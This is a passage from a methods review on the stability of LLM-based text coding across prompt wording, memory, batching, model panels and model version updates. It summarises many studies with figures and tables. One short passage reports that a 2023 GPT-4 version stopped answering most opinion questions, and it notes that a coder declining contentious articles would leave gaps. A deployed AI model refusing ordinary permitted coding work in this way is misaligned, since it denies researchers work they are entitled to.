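The prompt stability score of Barrie and colleagues has two parts: alpha between repeated runs of one prompt, and alpha between paraphrases of that prompt. Comparing paraphrases takes four steps:

1. A separate paraphrasing model rewrites the prompt ten times. The line that fixes the format of the answer stays as it was.
2. The coding model codes the same texts once with each version.
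3. The researcher calculates alpha across the versions, as if each were a different coder.
4. The researcher repeats this at 25 settings of the paraphraser's temperature, from 0.1 to 5, so that the wording moves further and further from the original.

The low settings matter most because they produce rewording that a colleague might suggest. At high settings the prompts can become garbled, so a low alpha there shows only that the codes get worse when the instructions are bad.

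Barrie and colleagues compared reruns of the same prompt with runs of paraphrased prompts on twelve tasks with up to 500 texts each, mostly using GPT-3.5. When the prompt was fixed, alpha was high on most tasks. When it was paraphrased, alpha fell below 0.8 or swung widely on seven of the twelve, while the wording was still close to the original. Most of those seven would have passed a test that only reran the same prompt. They were the tone of news articles (all articles, and short ones only), stance towards Donald Trump (with two categories and with three), the issue a survey respondent named as most important (with six categories and with twelve), and a prediction of how a person would vote from a profile without party or ideology. Telling Republican senators' tweets from Democratic ones and placing British manifestos on the left or right did not have this problem.

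The low scores had different causes. On the survey answers, the model often failed to return a code in the required format, and alpha rose sharply once the researchers removed the malformed outputs. Codes for the voter profiles stayed unstable even then, probably because the profiles contain too little information to determine the answer. GPT-4o mini was more stable than GPT-3.5 on three of the four worst remaining tasks, so these results probably overstate the problem for current models.

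Two prompt wordings can have a high agreement score and still cause a break in a series if a study switches between them. Suppose one wording codes 20% of articles as yes, and another codes 27% as yes, including all of the first 20%. Alpha between the two is about 0.80, but switching from the first to the second would raise the reported share by seven percentage points.

### How far can a rewording move the codes?

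Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, and gave them to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0. One task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a location. GPT-4o mini matched the reference labels on 80.8% of the questions with its best prompt and 54.6% with its worst. Llama ranged from 75.6% to 39.2%. GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question" and its worst "If someone asks the following question". Both prompts list the six category names without defining them, so the boundary between "entity" and "description" is left more open to interpretation than it would be with a proper codebook.

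The other task was to place 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale of truth. Liu concludes that wording matters much less when the answer depends on knowledge the model already has, but that conclusion depends on how one counts agreement. On Liu's graded measure, which counts codes one step apart as 80% agreement, every prompt was about equally close to the right answers. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the statements. On the interpretive question task, GPT-4o mini's prompts agreed on 71% of questions on average. So when the codes are treated as categories, the factual task was no more stable than the interpretive one.

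Camuffo and colleagues isolated the effect of wording more clearly, but with only one pair of texts. They asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, repeating the question 20 times for each version of the prompt. Results differed across five wordings with the same intended meaning. Restructuring the sentence shifted the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other wordings, and turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points from the original. Using synonyms made no significant difference.

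Their headline range of 12 to 85 points for all design choices includes changes that alter the question. The 85-point gap is between a model told to answer as the start-up's founder and one told to answer as an environmental activist, and people in those roles might disagree too. Asking which plan was better written, instead of which was more likely to succeed, shifted the answers by about 12 points, as it should. The 12 to 13 points that a plan gained from a sentence saying that Elon Musk or Peter Thiel backed it, rather than an unknown person, are harder to justify. Every test used the same two plans, so the figures show how far one judgement can move. Across a thousand articles, most of them easy to code, a much smaller share of codes would probably change.

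Many researchers hope to steady the codes by following standard advice to give the model an expert persona, tell it to reason step by step, and include coded examples. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested all three on six open-weight models and four political science tasks, using the same hardware and prompt templates throughout. Each piece of advice helped some models and hurt others. The table gives F1 for two of the tasks, coding whether sentences in European Parliament speeches present environmental impacts as near or distant and coding the tone of economic news.

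| Change to the prompt | Model | Task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded examples | DeepSeek R1 | Near or distant | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Expert persona | Llama 3.1 | Near or distant | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 | Near or distant | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Economic tone | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Personas and step-by-step instructions changed F1 by close to zero on average across the models. Adding examples lowered the average scores of the two strongest models, GPT OSS by 0.04 and Qwen 3 by 0.03. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, since the models ran at temperatures of 0.6 to 1. The large differences in the table are probably real, although one part of the near-or-distant task uses only about 45 sentences.

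### Does the wording matter, or the rules?

Other evidence suggests that a model can ignore even wild changes in a prompt's style. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) make this a condition for trusting a model's ratings, which should survive a rewording but respond to a small, real change in the definition. According to Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) in *The signal is the ceiling*, Asirvatham and colleagues tested 100 versions of a rating prompt, from a 32-word telegraphic note to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, and the correlations hardly changed. This is reassuring about the ranking of texts but less so about trends, because correlations don't show whether one prompt leads to harsher ratings than another.

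Hong and colleagues note that those 100 versions changed only the text around the task, whereas their own prompt changed the decision procedure. They had GPT-4.1 read the comments of about 10,000 baseball fans and predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan gave the day out. The new prompt told the model to look first for an overall verdict, then weigh the good against the bad, and finally not to penalise isolated complaints too heavily. The share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating rose from 67% to 69%. This is weak support for the view that the structure of the decision is what matters, because the gain is small, the new prompt also asked for a written rationale, and predicting someone's rating is a rather different task from applying a category.

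Nakamura and colleagues' results support the view better, since rewriting a vague codebook raised agreement far more than their optional prompt parts did. Surface wording plausibly has the most influence where the prompt defines little, as in the prompts of Liu and of Camuffo and colleagues. McLaren and colleagues' results don't fit this neatly, because their prompts contained full codebook definitions and a persona line still cut Llama's score on one task by more than half.

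People react to changed instructions too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave ten variants of the same instructions to five open-weight models and to online participants, each of whom saw only one variant per task. They measured how far the distribution of answers under each variant was from the distribution under the basic instructions, with 0 meaning no difference. Replacing the names of emotions with synonyms shifted people's answers by 0.44 and the models' answers by 0.35 to 0.48. The other variants shifted people's answers by 0.29 to 0.34. People's figures never came near zero, because only ten people answered each version for each text and chance alone produced some difference.

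On a scale of offensiveness, reversing the order of the labels shifted Mixtral 8x7B's responses by 0.48, while changing the conjunction shifted them by 0.10. People's responses shifted by 0.32 and 0.31. Typing errors in the labels also strongly affected some models but hardly affected people. The participants had no training and gave their own impressions, so coders who know a codebook well might react even less. A human team would still notice a break in its series if someone renamed the categories, but with a model, correcting a spelling mistake in a category name may be enough to cause one.

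### Editing the prompt in the middle of a series

The prompt contains the codebook, so editing the prompt partway through a series revises the codebook, even if the meaning seems unchanged. The answer format is part of the codebook too. Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the statement that one business plan was better than the other. The model almost always answered no when the choice was yes or no, but leaned towards agreeing when it had to use a five-point scale or give a probability. If the researchers in the distrust example switched to a five-point scale to get finer data and then converted the scores back to yes and no, their series could jump at the date of the change.

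The temptation is to repair mistakes as they turn up. Each repair may improve this year's codes, but it also separates them from last year's. McLaren and colleagues recommend freezing the instructions before coding begins, and judging the final prompt on human-coded texts that played no part in writing it, since a prompt revised again and again to fit one sample may do no better on others. A simpler option, they point out, is to give the model exactly the codebook the human coders used. (Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the most interesting trend is a separate danger.)

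A prompt tuned to one model, like a codebook refined for one model, may work badly with another. Hong and colleagues' improved prompt put 69% of GPT-4.1's predictions within one point. The share was back at 67% with the newer GPT-5.2 and was about 61% with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. They didn't run the plain prompt on those two models, so part of the drop may be due to the models themselves. McLaren and colleagues provide clearer evidence. The same persona line that modestly improved GPT OSS lowered Llama 3.1's average F1 from about 0.40 to below 0.30.

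When a project changes models, its existing prompt may work poorly with the new model. But if researchers also retune the prompt, they can't tell whether a change in the codes came from the prompt or the model. To separate the two effects, they would have to run both prompts on both models with the same texts.

### Memory of earlier codes

An agent coder may keep a record of its earlier codes, unlike a model that codes each text in a separate call. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2025), in *Memory Is All You Need*, tested how such a record affects coding. Before each new text, they sent GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B up to 200 of the latest texts with the codes the model had given them, without saying whether those codes were right. One dataset had 600 sentences from European party manifestos, 151 (25.2%) of which human coders had marked as nostalgic. The last column follows from the precision and recall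 they report.

| Model | Memory | Nostalgic sentences found | Share of all sentences coded nostalgic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 40.7% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 81.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 21.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 89.7% | 34.5% |

Memory made both GPT-4o and Llama better coders, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend it. But a project that switched it on between two years would have reported that nostalgia had doubled with GPT-4o, or nearly quintupled with Llama, even though the model's parameters were the same. The direction of the change is hard to predict. On 600 tweets, half of them uncivil, memory lowered the share that GPT-4o coded as uncivil from about 67% to 57%. Memory also made the nostalgia codes less repeatable. The standard deviation of F1 across ten runs rose from 0.015 to 0.024 for GPT-4o and from 0.011 to 0.022 for Llama.

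Even if memory stays on throughout, each code depends on the texts that came before it. The model codes the first article with no history and the 201st with 200 earlier codes in memory. If many of those are yes codes, the model may become more or less likely to give another. The researchers had raised the share of nostalgic sentences in their sample, since only about 13% of the original sentences were nostalgic, and they did not try other mixtures. In a real series, the mixture would change whenever the level of distrust did.

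Their second method avoids part of this. The model first codes a training set of 120 texts and is told after each one whether it was right. The researchers then save that conversation and send the same copy with every later text. With this method, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.804 on the nostalgic category, compared with 0.753 with the running memory. The saved history also suits a series because it works like a very long fixed prompt and does not grow with the data.

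### Several texts in one call

Putting many texts into one request saves money because the request includes the codebook only once. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how this affects accuracy, using eight commercial models and 3,962 tweets that trained assistants had coded. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per call was within two percentage points of accuracy with one. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. Seven of the eight models could code up to ten variables at once with little or no loss of accuracy, but lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points when asked for 25. Padding a prompt to the same length with background text did not reduce accuracy, so the losses came from the number of things to code.

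Accuracy is a poor test for this problem, though. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order, so they could not see whether a tweet's code changes when its neighbours do. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, put the same 2,000 texts into new random batches of 25 and compared the results. Five small open-weight models changed 11% to 22% of their decisions when judging harm in social media comments or grading short answers. Rewording the instruction or renaming the labels that number the texts changed far fewer. The models still separated the human-coded classes about equally well, because they rated some texts higher and others lower. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On star ratings for reviews, an easy task, the small models changed 3% to 4%. Judging harm is closer to ordinary coding than grading is, so the harm figures are more relevant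 here.

Xie and Alanwar explain how neighbouring texts can change so many codes by assuming that the model gives each text a hidden score and codes it yes if the score is above a threshold. If half the texts lie above the threshold, neighbours that account for only 1% of the variance in scores flip 4.5% of the codes, and neighbours that account for 10% flip 14.4%. When the neighbours' influence is small, the share of codes flipped grows with the square root of the variance they account for.

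Most of the effect came from the order of the neighbours and the text's own place in the batch, and a smaller part came from which texts the neighbours were. When the other texts were reordered, the code for the first text, which the model codes before any other, changed in 4% of cases, compared with roughly 10% to 12% for texts in later places. To find out why, the researchers edited the batch while the model was partway through it. Replacing the model's earlier codes with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9% to 26%, so the decisions depended on both the model's earlier answers and the other texts.

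Taking a majority vote over nine different orders of each batch still left 52% to 60% of the flips. Batched codes also differed systematically from codes given one at a time. Majority votes over 15 random batches disagreed with the one-at-a-time codes on 8% to 18% of harm and grading decisions. Moving a project from single texts to batches therefore amounts to changing its coder.

A further problem in a series is that researchers naturally put articles from the same month in the same prompt. If an editorial looks milder next to angrier ones, the model will then understate a rise in distrust. Xie and Alanwar recommend coding ambiguous texts one per prompt and saving most of the cost by having the server store the shared instructions between calls. For a monthly series, this is probably worth the extra money.

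### Web look-up and surrounding software

An agent with web access bases its codes on what it finds online as well as on the text. *GPT as a measurement tool* relies most heavily on such searches. To measure how schools in each US county teach American history, its system searched the web for evidence of the curriculum, wrote a report on each county, and then ranked the reports on features such as praise for rugged individualism. If someone repeated the search a year later with the same model, some pages would have vanished and others appeared, so a county could move up or down the ranking without any school changing its lessons.

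Looking things up can also change how an agent codes old texts. Suppose an article from 2024 accuses a minister of lying, and a court confirms the accusation in 2026. An agent that checks the web may code the article as distrust in 2024 and as plain reporting in 2026. Researchers can prevent this by saving what the agent retrieved and recoding from the saved copy, as they could with the saved county reports.

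In the ranking step, the system compares reports two at a time and adjusts their scores as chess ratings do, so each score is relative to the other reports in the pool. If researchers ranked each year's articles separately, the average score would be about the same every year, no matter how much distrust had grown.

Software can also change the codes when the prompt stays the same. McLaren and colleagues ran their models through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, which sets the temperature to 0.8 when the model's own documentation gives none. A new release with a different default would change the codes of anyone who had not set the temperature explicitly. If the program that reads the model's answers discards malformed ones, as Barrie and colleagues did in their check, and difficult texts produce more of them, the published share overrepresents the easier texts. A coding agent's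 harness also supplies its own instructions and tools, and an update can change these while the researcher's prompt and the model stay the same. A software change is harmless only if the model still receives the same input and settings and the program still reads its answers in the same way.

### Panels of models

Some projects have several models code each text and combine the codes. Suppose three models each have the old coder's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95, their errors are independent, and 20% of articles are truly distrustful.

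| Rule for coding an article yes | Reported share |
|---|---|
| All three models say yes | 10.3% |
| At least two say yes | 18.5% |
| At least one says yes | 31.3% |

Changing one line of the script can thus triple the share reported from the same three frozen models. Real models share some of their errors, as Camuffo and colleagues warn, so the rows would differ less, and the panel would correct fewer mistakes than its size suggests. Replacing one member can matter as much as changing the rule. When Camuffo and colleagues had six models compare the two business plans, the share of answers favouring the first plan ranged from 15% to 100%. If the other members of a panel are evenly split, the replacement's answer determines the result.

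Many agent systems let models read one another's codes before they answer. This breaks Krippendorff's rule that coders must work independently, because one model can copy another's answer. Models probably do copy earlier codes, or at least react to them, since those in Xie and Alanwar's experiment changed up to 23% of their decisions when they saw different earlier codes.

In the distrust example, the old and new coders, working separately, disagree on 164 of 1,000 articles and have a kappa of 0.54. If the new coder sees the old one's codes and adopts them in half of the disputed cases, kappa rises to 0.76 and the gap between their reported shares shrinks from six points to three, but only because the new coder has copied some of the old one's answers. Once the old coder retires and the new one works alone, the other three points return and look like a real change. An agent that takes over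 a series should therefore code the comparison texts without access to the old codes, including any left in its memory or in the project's files.

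## What happens to the codes when the model version changes?

A project can keep its prompt, batches and software the same and still have its coder change, because the company behind the model has replaced it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to this problem. The study gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

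The first version of the paper tested only 500 numbers, all prime. It reported a much larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that most of this fall came from testing only primes. With 500 composite numbers added, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The critics argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability. The March version does much better in the revised paper, probably because many of the composites tested there are easy, such as even numbers, which the critics left out.

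The distinction between capability and behavior matters little to someone coding texts. In the revised test, the June GPT-4 labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, so a series tracking the share of primes would have dropped almost to zero, regardless of what the model could still do.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to opinion questions between the March and June versions, while running either version twice changed only 3% to 7%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of these questions in March but 22.1% in June, when it would reply, for example, that it had no personal opinions. A coder that started declining to code contentious articles would leave gaps in a series about distrust.

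### Sorting comments with five successive models

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied a task much closer to content analysis. Five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, coded 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic. Each model ran at temperature 0 with four different prompts. The study treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of these comparisons.

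One of those moves was hard to avoid, because OpenAI was about to withdraw text-davinci-003 and offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as its replacement. With the most detailed prompt, which explained what counts as toxic, the old model coded 93.8% of the 1,000 comments correctly and the new one 73.3%. Only 41 comments (4.1%) were toxic, so at most 41 of each model's errors can have been missed cases, and the rest must have been false alarms. If every answer was one of the two labels, the old model labeled between 2% and 10% of the comments as toxic and the new one between 23% and 31%.

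The effect of an update also depended on the texts and the prompt. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the comments by 11.8 points on average and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the comments fell from 77% to 67% with the plainest prompt and rose from 73% to 77% with a prompt that included two examples. Anyone using the general model name would have switched between these versions without noticing.

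Across all the updates, 10.9% of codes went from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues found that the model gave the same answer in all 20 runs for 63.8% of the texts involved. A researcher who reran the model to find the unstable texts would therefore have missed most of the codes at risk from an update. These models are obsolete, and current ones make far fewer errors on such a simple task, so the percentages here are a poor guide to the size of the effects in 2026.

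### Five upgrades on the same essays

Sunkavalli ran the largest recent test of models as graders, registering the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve models from four companies, including five pairs of older and newer models, scored up to 2,377 school essays three times each. Of these essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored out of 1,000, and 1,400 were in English.

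The table shows how the average score changed when the newer model replaced the older one. A minus sign means the newer model gave lower scores. Agreement is the weighted kappa between the model's scores and the human scores on the Portuguese essays. The last column averages the results for four sets of English essays, converted to the same 1,000-point scale.

| Upgrade | Portuguese essays | Agreement, old → new | English essays |
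|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | +33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | −6 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | +103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | −20 |

All five shifts on the Portuguese essays were larger than chance could plausibly produce. A school that used the Sonnet models and upgraded each time would have seen its pupils' scores rise by 45 points and then fall by 133, even if the pupils had written the same essays. On the English essays, the second of those upgrades made the scoring slightly more lenient. The English result is less secure, because Sunkavalli's rewording of the instructions changed the order of the models from lenient to strict a good deal in English but not in Portuguese.

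Run-to-run noise cannot explain these shifts. When one model scored the same Portuguese essay again, the total typically moved by about 43 points, so the 19-point Opus shift would go unnoticed on a single essay. But averaging over 977 essays with three scores each reduces that noise to less than one point, far smaller than the shift. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved no model's average by more than 9 points. Averaging repeated scores did not make the models as accurate as a person. The best model matched one trained rater more closely than a second trained rater did on only one of the four English sets.

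The 12 models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3) to 189 below it (Sonnet 4.6). The models' correlations with the human scores were similar and did not show this spread.

Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes severity while weighted kappa stays within 0.02 of its old value. The data refuted this. In four of the five upgrades, kappa clearly changed too, so a project that monitored agreement would have had some warning. In the fifth, from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, kappa stayed at 0.38 even though the average score fell 71 points, from about 30 above the human average to about 40 below it. Kappa didn't change because the two versions were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. A project that tracked only kappa would have missed the drop, but rescoring a small set of essays with both versions would have revealed it.

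Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosted service, so each shift could come from new parameters, a change in how the service ran the model, or both.

### Three ways a scale can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed that doubt for three open-weight models by fixing the exact parameters of the old and new versions. They describe a model's score for a text as

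score = g(w · z + b).

Here z is the model's assessments of the text on several criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a number on the scale. A new model version can change w, b or g.

If only the origin b changes, every text moves by the same amount on the underlying scale, so the texts keep their order. Researchers can recalibrate the old scores to match the new ones.

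If a new model version weights features differently, it can change the order of the texts. Suppose a coder rates distrust by adding points for accusations and hostile tone. An article with 3 points for accusations and 1 for tone scores 4, as does an article with 1 and 3. A new version that gives tone half its former weight scores them 3.5 and 2.5. No formula applied to the old scores can recover this difference, because the old scores were identical. The texts have to be recoded with the new version.

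If g becomes almost flat, nearly every text gets the same score, and recalibration cannot recover the differences between texts. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a version at all.

A new model version can change a category in the same ways. It may apply "expresses distrust" more or less readily (a moved origin), apply it to different articles (a changed order), or code nearly all articles the same way (lost resolution).

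The models scored the soundness of 348 machine-learning research proposals, including 48 anchors, a fixed set of proposals, some known to be sound and others known to be flawed. Differences in the table are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
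| Average score, other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (possibly zero) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Extra turnover in the top 30%, beyond reruns | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |
| Main failure | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |

Reruns of a single version also changed which proposals ranked in the top 30%, so the third row counts only the turnover beyond that noise.

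The version change affected trend estimates least for Qwen, because a correction fitted to a representative sample removed most of the shift in its average. The correction did little for the codes of individual proposals, but much of the remaining difference was probably run-to-run noise.

Gemma's average shift was small, but the new version was stricter by 0.80 SD on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 SD on the strongest third. If a coder of distrust changed like this, the size and even the direction of the break would depend on the mix of articles in the year of the upgrade, so subtracting a constant would not correct it.

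Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written explanations were specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of scoring, its lists separated sound from flawed proposals better than its predecessor's did. The model failed only at converting its assessments into scores. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning increased the spread of scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the old version's 0.94. The same model scored 48 pieces of computer code normally, with no single value making up more than 31% of its scores. A researcher would have missed the problem by reading a sample of the explanations or testing the model on another kind of text, but would have found it by counting how often the model used each score.

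### Does the new version simply know more?

Perhaps a new version scores differently because it knows more about the subject, or because it saw some of the proposals in training. In that case the two versions should agree once both have the same information. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding material to the prompt:

1. Both versions scored each proposal with the scoring rules alone.
2. They scored it again with a packet of neutral facts that a third model had extracted from the proposal. As a placebo, they also scored it with a packet of general facts about the field.
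3. They scored it with a short list of defects drawn from human reviewers' comments. The placebo here was a list belonging to a different proposal.

Qwen and Gemma went through all three steps, and Mistral went through only the first and third. For Qwen and Gemma, the real facts narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the test rules out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. The placebo packets narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, so the small change seems to have come from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content. The defect lists narrowed the gap for Qwen, but a registered replication on Mistral found no effect.

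This makes it unlikely that adding background information to the prompt would keep a series consistent across model versions. It is weaker evidence that the versions do not differ in knowledge, because the fact packets covered only about 5% of the problems reviewers had confirmed in the proposals, and the defect lists only 29%. Nobody has tried the experiment with material written by experts.

Zhang and Yang also had another model compare the old and new versions' explanations. Among proposals whose score changed by at least a point, the two explanations made essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the newer version cited different defects. If that also happens with codebooks, an upgrade changes how the model interprets the texts as well as its threshold for assigning a code.

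### Newer is harsher, newer is better

Newer models do not always grade more strictly, contrary to a common assumption that Zhang and Yang tested. Sachdeva and Boudol's more capable models did tend to be more severe about hate speech, but the correlation of 0.52 leaves almost three quarters of the variation in severity unexplained, and it poorly predicts how severity will change from one version to the next. The newer version was more lenient in two of Sunkavalli's five upgrades on the Portuguese essays, and in Qwen's upgrade on the proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the other proposals. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro was more lenient than its smaller V4 Flash by 0.42 SD.

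Zhang and Yang offer a plausible reason why upgrades shift scores in different directions. The old Qwen scored sound proposals too low and the old Gemma scored flawed ones too high, so to improve, Qwen had to become more lenient and Gemma stricter. If that is right, the direction of a shift depends on the old version's particular mistakes, and a researcher can learn it only by comparing both versions with trusted codes on the same kind of text. A comparison on one task can't be relied on for another. Mistral's upgrade made it 0.79 SD more lenient on computer code, but Qwen's had no detectable effect there.

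Newer models do not always code better either. Sonnet 4.6 agreed less with the human essay scores than Sonnet 4.5 did. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o repeatedly labelled texts for errors in thinking, such as assuming the worst. Agreement between runs of the same model, measured with a version of kappa for several coders, was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for GPT-4o at the same temperature. The task is a real classification task, but this comparison measures consistency, not accuracy.

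*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared models along two upgrade paths. One moved to larger models of the same generation, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters up to 32 billion, and the other followed successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. The models mostly chose the better of two answers, which is closer to assigning a category than essay scoring is. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, nine of them between MiniMax releases, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, and both were the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next one. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the highest rate of the four releases.

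Evaluator-replacement ambiguity is the difficulty of knowing why a result changes after someone replaces the model. The new model may be more accurate, biased in a different direction or weak on different texts, or the software may be parsing its answers differently. Measuring accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

Upgrading to a better model can improve a project's codes but make the new ones incomparable with the old. Of the six open-weight models that Zhang and Yang compared, Gemma 4 followed the human reviewers' soundness ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. But its judgments about which proposals were best differed sharply from its predecessor's.

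### When researchers see no change

The test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. If the two are similar, it finds no change, however many answers are different. The MiniMax result therefore doesn't show that a project could move from one release to the next without harm. In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical exam fell by about four points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

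Such a test can also miss a shift in a reported share. If the new version detects one more true case and raises one more false alarm, accuracy stays the same, but there are two more yes codes. In the distrust example, the reported share rose from 20% to 26% while accuracy fell by only two points.

Small samples can also make it hard to tell whether a version change affected the codes. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) had ChatGPT rate 265 prompts written by programmers from 0 to 2 on context, specificity and verification. Partway through, between November 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT moved from version 5.1, which had scored 222 prompts, to version 5.2, which scored the remaining 43. The researchers compared both versions' scores with human codes and found "no systematic differences".

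Only 80 of the 265 prompts had human codes. The counts also suggest that the two versions scored different kinds of prompt. Exactly 43 prompts came from proposed code changes that the project had closed without accepting, and exactly 222 came from the other three groups. If the researchers scored the closed group last, version 5.2 scored only that group, in which just 13 prompts had human codes. If the model had matched people on 10 of those 13, its true rate of agreement could be from about 46% to 95%. The human codes for those 13 prompts were also unreliable, because on two of the three ratings the two coders agreed less often than chance would predict before they discussed their differences.

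Even 43 usable codes would have been too few to show whether the update changed the coding. If the old coder in the distrust example had coded 222 articles and the new one 43 others, a test would detect the gap between their reported shares, 20% and 26%, only about one time in eight. Detecting a change would be harder still if the two sets came from different sources, because differences between the coders would be mixed up with differences between the texts. The finding of no change is compatible with either a harmless update or a serious one. Running version 5.2 on the 222 earlier prompts would have allowed a much better comparison at little cost.

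### From scores to categories

Most of the recent evidence comes from models that grade essays or proposals, which is a different kind of measurement from a yearly count of distrustful articles. But the essay grading resembles coding, because graders of the Portuguese essays rated five skills separately, each on six levels from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Sonnet 4.6's 133-point drop is equivalent to lowering two thirds of those ratings by one level. A project with an ordered scale, such as the four-point rating of election coverage, could have similar problems.

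For a yes/no category, the effect of a shift in scores depends on how many texts lie near the boundary. Suppose a coder gives each article a hidden score for distrust, the scores follow a bell curve, and the coder answers yes for the top 20%. If a new version scored every article 0.33 SD higher, as Qwen 3.6 did with proposals, it would answer yes for about 30%. The increase would be smaller for many real categories, which have fewer borderline cases than a bell curve implies. For example, most articles plainly do or plainly do not advise readers to ignore official advice. A written codebook also defines the boundary more precisely than an instruction to judge soundness does.

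Other evidence suggests that the effect will not always be small. Zhang and Yang converted scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 into yes/no decisions by accepting proposals that scored 6 or more, and the two versions disagreed on 33% of 220 proposals. Most of those disagreements were probably proposals that only GPT-5.5 rejected, since it was much stricter on average. Ma and colleagues found large effects on an actual category, including on texts that the models coded with complete consistency. By contrast, Pangakis and Wolken found little change in GPT-4's average accuracy on 14 political and social coding tasks over seven months of 2023. How much a version change matters seems to depend heavily on the task, even for the same two versions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the versions with the 133-point gap, to rank models by the quality of their answers. Only about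 5 of the 45 pairs of ranked models changed order, and the paper compares this change with the noise from rerunning a single version.

The research lacks a direct test on current models, in which several successive versions apply the same social-science codebook to the same texts and researchers report how the share in each category changes. Each version would have to be run more than once to separate the effect of updates from noise, and the texts would have to come from several periods to show whether the effect depends on their date. The codebook would also have to include rare categories, because false positives distort their shares most.

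There is even less evidence on agent coders. The closest case may be a small agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions in the study by Chen and colleagues. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 to 37.8% with the June version. In one example, the March model found the right answer, but the surrounding software rejected its format. A model update can therefore change an agent coder's codes by changing how the surrounding software handles the model's output, even if that software stays the same and the model reads the texts as before.

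## Can a study keep the same model for years?

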